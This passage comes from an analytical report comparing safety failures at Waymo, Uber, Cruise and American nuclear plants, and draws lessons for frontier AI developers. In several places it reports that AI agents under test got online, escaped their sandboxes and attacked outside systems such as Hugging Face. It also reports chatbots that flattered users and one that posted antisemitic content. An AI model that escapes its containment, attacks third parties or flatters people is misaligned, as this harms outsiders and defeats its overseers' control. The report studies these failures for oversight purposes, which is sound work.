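Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of the three. According to its safety data, its cars had driven about 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, including those that other people caused, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table combines Waymo's figures with those in EVwire's summary of the same update. The crash counts are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

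| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals show how much the reduction could vary by chance, given the number of Waymo crashes. They leave out any error in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, chance alone could not plausibly explain differences this large.

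An earlier version of the comparison has been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, analysed 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Kusano works for Waymo, so the study was not independent.

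The human benchmark is open to criticism because people don't report every minor crash, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo (2023) has itself said a fair comparison must also account for the type of road, traffic, weather and time of day. An average over all drivers includes drunk ones, so a car that beats it may not be safer than a sober, careful driver.

Results for a single city can be weak evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of no serious crashes.

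Hawkins reports in The Verge that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Crash statistics, for example, leave out dangerous driving that does not cause a crash.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 violations and schools in Atlanta nine.

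Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on November 17, 2025. In December it filed a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four further violations in Austin between the update and late January. Waymo had also refused the school district's request to stop operating while school buses were running.

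One of the later violations involved a human mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12 and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus had active signals. The employee answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

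Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the violations had caused a collision and that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Comparing the two requires knowing Waymo's share of the traffic. Suppose human drivers commit 5,000 violations in half a school year and Waymo's cars commit 24. If Waymo's cars make up 1 per cent of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus, their violation rate is about half the human rate, but if they make up 0.1 per cent, it is about five times the human rate.

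On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a new one, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the November 2025 update. NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but has not reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

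The NTSB opened its own investigation of the Austin incidents in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. It is also investigating a collision that month in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

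Recognising a bus's signals in varied conditions is a technical problem, but Waymo's managers chose to keep the cars driving near the buses before anyone had confirmed that the repair worked. They could have suspended service in Austin while the buses were running, without first improving the software. OpenAI's managers made a similar choice when they restarted their cyber evaluations a day after repairing a compromised server. Waymo's choice is easier to defend than OpenAI's because, if Waymo's crash figures are right, sending its passengers to human drivers would also have had risks.

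### Why did the three firms have different records?

Waymo's record counts against the strongest claim about task difficulty, that any firm trying to build self-driving cars will fail badly. Competitive pressure cannot be the whole explanation either, since all three firms were competing to build the same product. This leaves a substantial role for differences between the firms, which were not limited to leadership and organisation.

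Timing is the most serious complication in comparing the three companies. Waymo's project began four years before Cruise and six years before Uber's, and most of its recorded miles came long after the crash in Tempe. Sensors and software improved over those years. Uber's software from September 2018, six months after the crash, avoided the pedestrian in a simulation, although engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can easily fix that particular case.

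Differences in *roads* explain less of the gap between the companies. About two thirds of Waymo's miles were in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, where the Uber accident happened, and the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Cruise accident happened. Waymo's cars have therefore succeeded in the same areas where Uber's and Cruise's failed, though not necessarily on the same streets or at the same times of day.

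Money allows a firm to wait until its product is ready, but having a rich owner doesn't ensure that it will. Cruise had General Motors behind it, just as Waymo had Google's parent company.

Pace of expansion is difficult to separate from leadership. If Waymo had fewer accidents because it expanded more slowly, its managers deserve some of the credit for that choice. Comparing only firms that expanded at the same speed would hide one of the main ways good leaders reduce risk. But patient investors may have made the slower pace possible, in which case different managers might have made the same choice.

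Chance also mattered when Cruise lost its permit. The October accident was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. According to The Verge, Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles without a human driver by December 2023. A firm that averaged one such accident every five million miles would have about a 24 per cent chance of having none in 7.1 million miles, so a clean record over that distance would have been weak evidence that Waymo was safer than Cruise. The evidence for Waymo is far stronger now, but Cruise's suspension ended the direct comparison in California.

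The firms could also learn from one another. After October 2023, every self-driving company in California knew that it could lose its permit for leaving a serious injury out of a briefing. If Waymo's managers became more open as a result, Cruise's failure contributed to Waymo's better behaviour. In an ideal experiment, the firms would not have influenced each other.

For these reasons, the crash rates alone cannot show how much leadership mattered. The investigations are better evidence because they identify decisions that another organisation with the same technology could have made differently. Uber could have kept two people in each car, and Cruise could have told the DMV about the dragging.

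### How far the comparison applies to AI developers

Self-driving firms can count the miles their cars drive, and police reports show roughly how often human drivers crash over the same distance. AI developers have no equivalent unit because their tests vary so much in risk. They also have no obvious human benchmark for how often agents escape from a sandbox.

Serious car accidents are also hard to miss. The woman in San Francisco needed an ambulance, and an official investigation would probably have found the dragging even if Cruise had never mentioned it. Anthropic, by contrast, took months to notice its models' breaches, so a clean record at an AI developer is harder to interpret.

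The task also changes faster for frontier AI developers than for self-driving car companies. Waymo's next million miles will resemble its last million unless it moves to new roads or makes large changes to its software. Frontier developers regularly train models that can do things their predecessors could not, so a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

Self-driving cars and AI agents can both harm people who never agreed to take the risk. Neither pedestrian had volunteered for a test, and Hugging Face had no part in the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked it. But a self-driving car can only hit someone nearby, and California could remove Cruise's driverless cars from its roads by suspending one permit. OpenAI's agents reached an outside company, and no regulator had approved the test or had a similar permit to suspend.

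AI developers can take only limited encouragement from Waymo, because it could start with a few cars in a few places and improve them over many years, and any one mistake endangered only the people around one car. An AI developer can follow that example only while its models' mistakes stay small enough to learn from.

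## American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Eighteen months earlier, almost the same accident had begun in a reactor from the same manufacturer at another company's plant, but nobody had passed the main lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. The owners of American reactors responded by setting up a private body to inspect every plant and circulate reports of what had gone wrong.

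### The warning from Davis-Besse

The earlier event happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling-water pipes. As water and steam escaped, the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressuriser rose because water surged towards the opening. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The event had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

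Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in a memo that an earlier incident could well have uncovered the reactor core and damaged the fuel if it had happened at full power. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions. Colleagues who dealt with customers worried that his advice might lead operators to fill the whole system with water, which they had been trained to avoid. They referred the question to another department, which had not settled it when the accident happened.

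Other warnings stalled, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis that April, and the manufacturer took nine months to answer. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC notified the plants. The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues but did not carry them through to a decision.

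Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran Three Mile Island, might have missed the lesson even if somebody had sent it. Analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports it received from other plants. A report could take months to reach the training department, which could take months more to read it. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The company had also had its own warning about a year before the accident, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the same reactor. Staff responded by adding an indicator light to the control room, but it showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

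### The accident and its causes

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the relief valve opened as designed and failed to close again. The operators trusted an indicator light that suggested it had closed, so the leak went on for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically at 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser and cut the flow to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps.

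Very little radiation escaped. In one projection, the expected number of extra cancer deaths among the 2 million people living within 50 miles was 0.7. But the accident destroyed much of the core, and the Kemeny Commission expected it to cost at least $1 billion.

Other investigations had blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it traced their actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It concluded that these conditions made such an accident "eventually inevitable". The Commission found serious faults at the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, so its report gives little support to an explanation based on one company's leadership. It also described how years without injury to the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction. Barkett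 and colleagues would call this false assurance from prior success.

The task-difficulty explanation is only partly convincing. Perrow made Three Mile Island his leading example of an accident that operators could not understand in time, but the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had understood this combination of failures a year in advance. The engineer's memo described something that had already happened at a similar plant, which weakens the objection that it stands out only in hindsight, among many warnings about things that never happened. The Kemeny Commission also thought that a few fairly inexpensive control-room changes would have made the accident much easier to manage.

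### How the companies inspect one another

The Kemeny Commission reported on October 30, 1979, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. It examines plants in roughly the following way:

1. Plants send INPO data on their equipment, operations and mishaps, so its staff can watch for decline between visits. Executives can use the same data to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).
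2. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies inspects the plant and watches people work.
3. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person.
4. INPO gives the plant a confidential rating. In the 1980s the scale ran from 1, the best, to 5.
5. The chief executives of all the companies meet to discuss the evaluations. Attendance is mandatory, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) explains, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.
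6. INPO returns early to plants with poor ratings to check their progress.

INPO also collects reports of mishaps, analyses them and tells every plant what to change, which nobody did properly after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. It accredits training programmes for operators and maintenance staff, and the NRC relies on this accreditation when it oversees training.

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but it can affect what a company pays for insurance, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer requires INPO membership and considers its ratings when setting premiums. The money involved is small compared with the cost of a long shutdown. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that chief executives' involvement was the key. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about its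 coal plants.

The companies that INPO inspects also govern it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an INPO board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities. This gives INPO authority with the people it needs to persuade, but also lets them influence how much pressure it puts on their companies.

### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on the industry after Three Mile Island, that reactor owners, unlike most rivals, helped one another perform better because an accident at any one plant could close all the others. A company could not protect itself just by running its own plants well, so even a well-run company had a selfish reason to care about the worst operator in the country.

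Events in 1979 made this fear reasonable. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC had several other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down for changes, although their owners had no part in it. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, though some of that fall may have come before the accident.

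American utilities also had less to lose by cooperating than most companies do. In 1979 each typically sold electricity in its own region at prices set by a state regulator, so it did not lose customers by teaching a neighbour how to maintain a valve. Rees's argument therefore depends on two conditions, a shared danger and weak competition, and the phrase "hostages of each other" describes only the first.

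### Did the plants become safer?

By the industry's own count, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. The NRC's count of significant events, which are mishaps with serious implications for safety, also fell steeply between the late 1980s and the end of the 1990s.

Fewer shutdowns suggest that equipment and staff had become more reliable, but they are an indirect measure of safety. In an automatic shutdown, a safety system works as intended. A shutdown also costs the owner money, so a company would want fewer of them even if it cared only about profit.

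Meltdowns are a more direct measure, but they are too rare to support a firm conclusion. American reactors had run for a total of about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. If the industry was bound to have exactly one meltdown in those 4,400 reactor-years, at a random time, there was about a 9 per cent chance that it would fall in the first 400. The record since Three Mile Island therefore makes a real improvement likely but does not prove it.

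INPO is only one possible cause of the improvement. After 1979 the NRC imposed many new requirements, owners replaced equipment, staff gained experience, and some plants later changed hands. These changes affected most of the industry at around the same time, and researchers have no similar plants without INPO to use as a comparison.

Regulation is the strongest rival explanation for improvements in equipment, although Elizabeth Nichols and Aaron Wildavsky warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each added safety device can interact with the rest of a plant and create new hazards. Regulation explains less about management. The NRC commissioned research in 1982 on how to regulate the quality of management, but it never got the measurable standards it wanted. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts that by the mid-1980s the NRC was deferring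 to INPO on such matters. If management improved across the industry, INPO probably deserves more credit for that than for improvements in equipment.

In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a policy scholar at the University of California, San Diego, credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with making the industry both safer and more profitable. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows the organisation well but is not a neutral judge of it. A researcher could test INPO's effect by checking whether plants improved soon after an inspection, compared with similar plants still waiting for theirs. Outsiders cannot easily do this because INPO does not publish its evaluations.

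### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric Company executives did not respond to pressure from INPO over their Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, INPO's president, recounted the history in a letter of January 11, 1988 to a committee of the company's board.

| INPO evaluation | Rating | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Not given in the letter | Clear evidence of decline |
| December 1985 | 5 | Standards "unacceptably low" |
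| October 1986 | 4 | Some improvement, but many mishaps due to weak supervision |
| September 1987 | 5 | Many of the same problems as in earlier years |

Pate had also written to the chief executive and met him privately. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 and wrote to the chief executive too. Neither Pate's efforts nor the NRC's had a lasting effect.

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. It had therefore begun by about the time of the October 1986 inspection, after which INPO raised the plant's rating. In later interviews, at least one person described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had correctly identified bad management,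 but only the informant's tip revealed how dangerous the situation had become. Staff knew about INPO's visits in advance, so the visits were unlikely to catch anyone sleeping.

The company's senior executives blamed the plant, whereas INPO blamed headquarters. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had found that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the causes lay in the corporate organisation, and that he had made this clear to the executives weeks earlier.

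The executives' other nuclear plant, Limerick, had very good ratings, so the same leadership did not produce the same results everywhere. This counts in their favour, but it does not excuse their response to Peach Bottom, because they had received detailed warnings about that plant for more than two years before the shutdown.

When the company forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC, its president, Austin (1988), wrote in the covering note that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Within weeks Austin resigned and the chairman announced his early retirement. INPO's pressure seems to have mattered, three years after its first warning. But the NRC had already closed the plant, so we can't tell whether the letter would have worked alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* reports that the first reactor restarted in May 1989 and the second that December.

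Closing the plant cost the company far more than criticism from its peers could have. The pressure to change came from the NRC, but INPO had already identified much of what was wrong, and the new management made many of the changes it had recommended.

### Davis-Besse again, in 2002

Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 event, had another serious mishap in June 1985. There were twelve separate equipment malfunctions in about twenty minutes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). The plant's worst failure came to light in 2002.

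This time the operator did receive a warning from another plant. In 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in tubes that pass through the steel lid of a reactor. The NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring, and the NRC let it run the reactor until mid-February.

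When workers finally inspected the lid, they found that boric acid leaking from the cooling water had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly. The acid had been leaking for years, and managers had repeatedly accepted incomplete cleaning and inspection of the lid.

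The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. INPO's teams visited while the corrosion was growing and did not find it. The reactor ran smoothly despite the hole in its lid, so shutdowns and other routine indicators would not have revealed the problem either.

The warning did not get to the people who needed it in 1978, and when it did in 2001, they put off acting on it. Sharing reports solves only the first problem. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown, so shared pressure affected the regulator as well as the firm.

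### Which conditions AI developers meet

Victor argues that AI companies could copy INPO, and *Live Science* likewise calls them hostages of one another. That is only partly true. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no authority closed Anthropic or Google, and a customer who lost faith in OpenAI could switch to one of them. An accident at one developer can therefore help its competitors. That could change if governments react to one firm's failure by restricting the whole industry. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says a shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026 showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight.

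Unlike the utilities, AI developers compete with one another. They sell similar products to the same customers and guard their methods closely. Victor expects few firms to lend out their best engineers or risk their secrets, so he suggests that a peer-review body hire its own engineers. But some useful information is much less sensitive. For example, a developer could have told its rivals that Irregular's test environments had an open internet connection without revealing anything about its own models.

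Inspectors also have to know what good practice looks like. American reactors were similar enough that an expert from one plant could recognise bad habits at another. Experts from rival AI developers could similarly judge each other's sandboxes, alarms and procedures for stopping a test. But nobody yet has a proven method of training a model that never tries to escape, so these experts could not recommend one.

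Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure needs a regulator's backing. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the commission that investigated the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, similarly argues that the offshore drilling industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough either. Victor thinks the American government may no longer be able to credibly threaten AI companies. The firms' voluntary agreement with the White House in September 2026 commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. It does not specify when the government could step in, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, though consumer-protection authorities might be able to punish a firm that breaks its public promises.

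Any such body for AI would also need to monitor training and testing, just as INPO inspects how a plant operates from day to day. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded organisation that would test models for up to 30 days before release, and the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. But tests before release would not have covered the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

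INPO also had the advantage that every American nuclear operator joined. As of July, xAI was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, the main AI industry safety group. INPO may now be losing this advantage. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* reports that only one of nine new reactor companies has joined. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, explained that businesses question anything that does not directly contribute to profit. The older companies joined when the accident at Three Mile Island was still recent, while the new ones have developed after more than four decades without another meltdown in the United States.

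## What the cases share and where they differ

Asking the same questions about every failure makes it easier to compare cases as different as a reactor meltdown and a chatbot that flattered its users. In the last column, two failures count as independent if no shared supplier, design or training method links them.

| Case | Immediate cause | Earlier warning | Who could have stopped it | Documented role of leaders | Similar failure elsewhere | Independent of it? |
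|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents got online through flaws in shared software | Staff saw the leak in May; two employees had emailed executives | On-call staff and research managers | Executives answered the emails by stressing speed | Anthropic, Meta, Google | Partly: different routes, similar training |
| Anthropic, from January 2026 | Open internet connection in a contractor's tests | None known | Anthropic or Irregular, by checking the connection | None known | OpenAI, Meta, Google | Partly of OpenAI's; not of the others |
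| Meta and Google, 2026 | The same open connection | None known | Either firm or Irregular, by the same check | Slow disclosure | OpenAI, Anthropic | Partly of OpenAI's; not of Anthropic's |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open internet access that testers had judged acceptable | OpenAI's disclosure four days before | The testers | None known | The developers' breaches | Partly: it tested two developers' models |
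| xAI, antisemitic posts | An update restored old instructions | Two earlier changes to Grok's prompt had gone wrong | Staff, by testing the instructions | Musk had publicly asked for a similar style | In part: other chatbots also please users | Unclear |
| xAI, sexualised images | Editing tools went live with weak limits | Safety staff repeatedly warned managers | The managers who approved the launch | Former staff say Musk resisted restrictions | None known on this scale | – |
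| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | A new training signal favoured flattery | Testers said the behaviour felt off | The staff who approved the release | OpenAI overruled the testers; executives' part unknown | Flattery at many developers | Probably not |
| Uber, 2018 | Software misjudged a pedestrian; the operator was watching a phone | Uber had caught 18 operators using phones | The operator, or managers, by keeping two people in the car | The company removed the second person to run more cars | Cruise, in part | Yes |
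| Cruise, 2023 | Software misread a collision and drove on | None known | Nobody in the car | Poor leadership after the accident | Uber, in part | Yes |
| Waymo, school buses | Cars passed stopped buses | Recorded violations; a school district's request | Managers, by suspending service near the buses | Waymo refused the request | None known | – |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A valve stuck open and operators cut back the pumps | The 1977 event at Davis-Besse; an engineer's memo | The manufacturer or the regulator, by telling the plants | Faults at several organisations | Davis-Besse, 1977 | No: same manufacturer |
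| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Operators slept on duty | Inspectors' findings from 1984 | Executives or the regulator | Executives had detailed warnings for over two years | None known | – |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Acid ate through the reactor's lid | Cracks at the Oconee plant in 2001 | The owner or the regulator, by inspecting sooner | Managers accepted incomplete inspections | Cracks at Oconee | No: similar reactors |

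Ten of these thirteen failures (77 per cent) followed some kind of warning, but nobody has counted similar warnings at firms where nothing went wrong. If 70 per cent of comparable firms receive such a warning in an ordinary year, the failing firms were only slightly more likely to have had one. How people responded to the warnings is more informative.

In almost every case, someone could have prevented the failure or stopped it sooner with methods that already existed. Most of these people were engineers, testers and middle managers. No public evidence shows that the decision reached the head of the organisation in the Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute or GPT-4o cases. Musk at xAI and the executives responsible for Peach Bottom are the clearest exceptions.

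The column on leaders also depends on what internal information outsiders could obtain. Reporters saw internal material from OpenAI and xAI, a law firm interviewed Cruise's staff, and the president of the nuclear inspection body described the Peach Bottom warnings in a letter. Google, Meta and Anthropic have had no comparable leak or inquiry about their breaches, so "none known" may only mean that nobody outside has looked.

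### What recurred

A failure can recur in its outcome, its causal path, or the way people handled warnings about it. People who argue about whether an incident "could happen here" often confuse the three.

In 2026, models being tested at four developers and a government institute attacked outside systems, but they got online by several routes. Closing one route therefore does little to make models less ready to use another. At OpenAI, for example, an agent reached the internet in September through a gap in the network filtering, after the company had repaired the routes used in July.

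Causal paths recurred where organisations had a physical or contractual link. Anthropic, Meta and Google used the same contractor, and the reactors at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse came from the same manufacturer. This kind of repetition is the easiest to prevent, because a single message to the right people could have prevented it in both cases.

The failure to act on warnings occurred in industries that share no technology, so how AI models work can't explain it. It took a different form in each case. The engineer's memo about Davis-Besse never became an instruction to operators. At Peach Bottom, the right people received the warning several times and did too little. OpenAI's testers had an impression, but the company wanted a measurement. Faster reporting would have helped in the first case but not in the other two.

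A rival that has checked its sandbox for OpenAI's specific software flaw has ruled out one way a similar failure could happen. It still doesn't know what its models would do with internet access or how its on-call staff would respond to a puzzling alert.

### Does the pursuit of profit make firms less safe?

The cases cannot show how often firms with similar pay, deadlines or owners avoided failure, but a few statistical studies from other industries compare firms that had accidents with firms that did not.

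One example concerns chief executives' pay. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Its owner gains if the share price rises above that price but loses nothing more if it collapses. Suppose the fixed price is $100 and a risky plan has an even chance of moving the shares from $100 to $130 or to $60. Shareholders lose $5 a share on average, while the executive gains an average of $15 per option. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), a university's article about a study by its own researchers, explains that boards grant options to offset the caution they expect from executives, who could lose their income and reputation if a bold plan failed.

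That study, *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015), tested whether options also make executives careless about product safety. According to a New York Times article quoted by Public Citizen, it covered companies with at least $10 million in sales and assets, in two industries that the American Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. It compared product recalls with the share of the chief executive's pay that came from options, averaged over two years. Companies that relied more on options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them. According to a press account reprinted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), moving from 25 to 75 per cent of pay in options raised the probability of a later recall by 35 per cent. This is probably a relative increase, in which case a 10 per cent chance of a recall would become 13.5 per cent.

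The link between options and recalls may not be causal, because a board with risky plans may choose both an adventurous executive and a pay package to match. If options do cause recalls, the leadership explanation needs amending, because an executive's carelessness would come partly from a contract the board wrote, and a successor on the same terms would have the same reason to be careless. Wowak and colleagues found a weaker link for founders and for chief executives who had served longer. Founders run several AI developers, including Anthropic and xAI, so the result may not apply well to them.

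Pressure from investors can also affect workers on the shop floor. Missing financial analysts' earnings forecasts can be expensive for a company. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) give the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22 per cent when it missed a forecast by one cent. They compared workplace injuries at companies that had just met or barely beaten their forecasts with injuries at other companies. Earlier research had found that companies in the first group were more likely to have manipulated their results to meet or beat the forecast.

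The data came from the American workplace safety regulator and covered individual stores and factories from 2002 to 2011. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that only just met their forecasts, against one in 27 at other companies, a rate about 12 per cent higher, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. Among the companies that only just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where discretionary spending had been cut and where each worker produced more. Caskey and Ozel infer that managers saved on training and supervision and that staff worked faster or longer.

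The link between pressure to meet forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where employers pay more compensation for injuries, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. The study is observational, and companies that narrowly meet or beat a forecast may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. But the pattern fits a version of the shared-pressure explanation in which outsiders can weaken the pressure's effect, though not remove it, by making injuries harder for managers to ignore.

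Nuclear power offers a sharper test because the same plants changed owners. Around 2000, American utilities, which had been able to pass their costs on to customers, sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. If the profit motive erodes safety, safety should have declined at the plants that were sold.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) concluded that safety improved at nuclear plants after they were sold. She used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unsold plants from the change at sold plants, so that improvements affecting the whole industry cancel out. For instance, if unplanned shutdowns fell by 0.5 a year at sold plants and by 0.3 at the rest, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 0.2 a year. In a summary of the work, Hausman reports reductions in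 malfunctions that disrupted power, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. She calls the estimates noisy because such events are rare. The sold plants also generated more electricity, which could have been expected to create more opportunities for accidents.

Her explanation is that a running reactor was very profitable in a competitive market and a closed one earned nothing, so owners had a selfish reason to avoid trouble. She adds that this incentive depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants, that an owner about to close a plant permanently might skimp on repairs, and that no one can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

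The improvement is now in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected several problems in the data and methods of earlier research on emergency shutdowns, and the effect became much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. This weakens the claim that profit-seeking owners made reactors safer, but it is not evidence that they made them more dangerous.

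Competition for profit seems to do the most damage where an accident costs the firm little or the cost arrives late. A reactor stops earning as soon as it shuts down, whereas a model that breaks into a stranger's server during a test does not interrupt its developer's sales, and the developer may not know about the break-in for months. In this respect, frontier AI looks more like the cases in the injury study than those in the reactor study. Firms under the same rules can still differ a great deal. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, a study of American nuclear data, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen start from the observation that safety varies widely between firms even where regulation is strict.

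### When another firm's failure helps

If firms reliably learned from their own and each other's failures, an incident at one would make the rest safer and failures would rarely recur. Research on rockets and airlines gives this idea some support.

*Failing to learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organisations around the world that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, and found that experience of failure improved later launches more than experience of success. Organisations also retained what they learned from failures for longer, according to a University of Colorado Denver release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The release points out that launch failures are high-profile and hard to conceal. Anthropic's breaches were neither high-profile nor hard to conceal, and nobody could learn from them while they looked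 like normal tests.

The airline evidence is more detailed. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined accidents and lesser incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, using 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year. It sorted the causes into 23 types and tested whether airlines learned more when their past mishaps had varied causes or similar ones. The analysis accounted for each airline's size, age, profits and number of previous events.

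The average rate was about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, but it was about 1.7 lower for an airline whose past events were more varied by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between airlines). Airlines became better at avoiding a particular cause only when it had produced accidents by itself, not when it had combined with other causes.

An airline executive told the researchers about two accidents at the airline within a year. A pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and maintenance workers forgot to replace the engine covers on another. The accidents seemed unrelated, but both crews had been hurrying in a company that prized on-time departures. One accident would have looked like a careless pilot, but two such different mistakes led the company to look for something they had in common.

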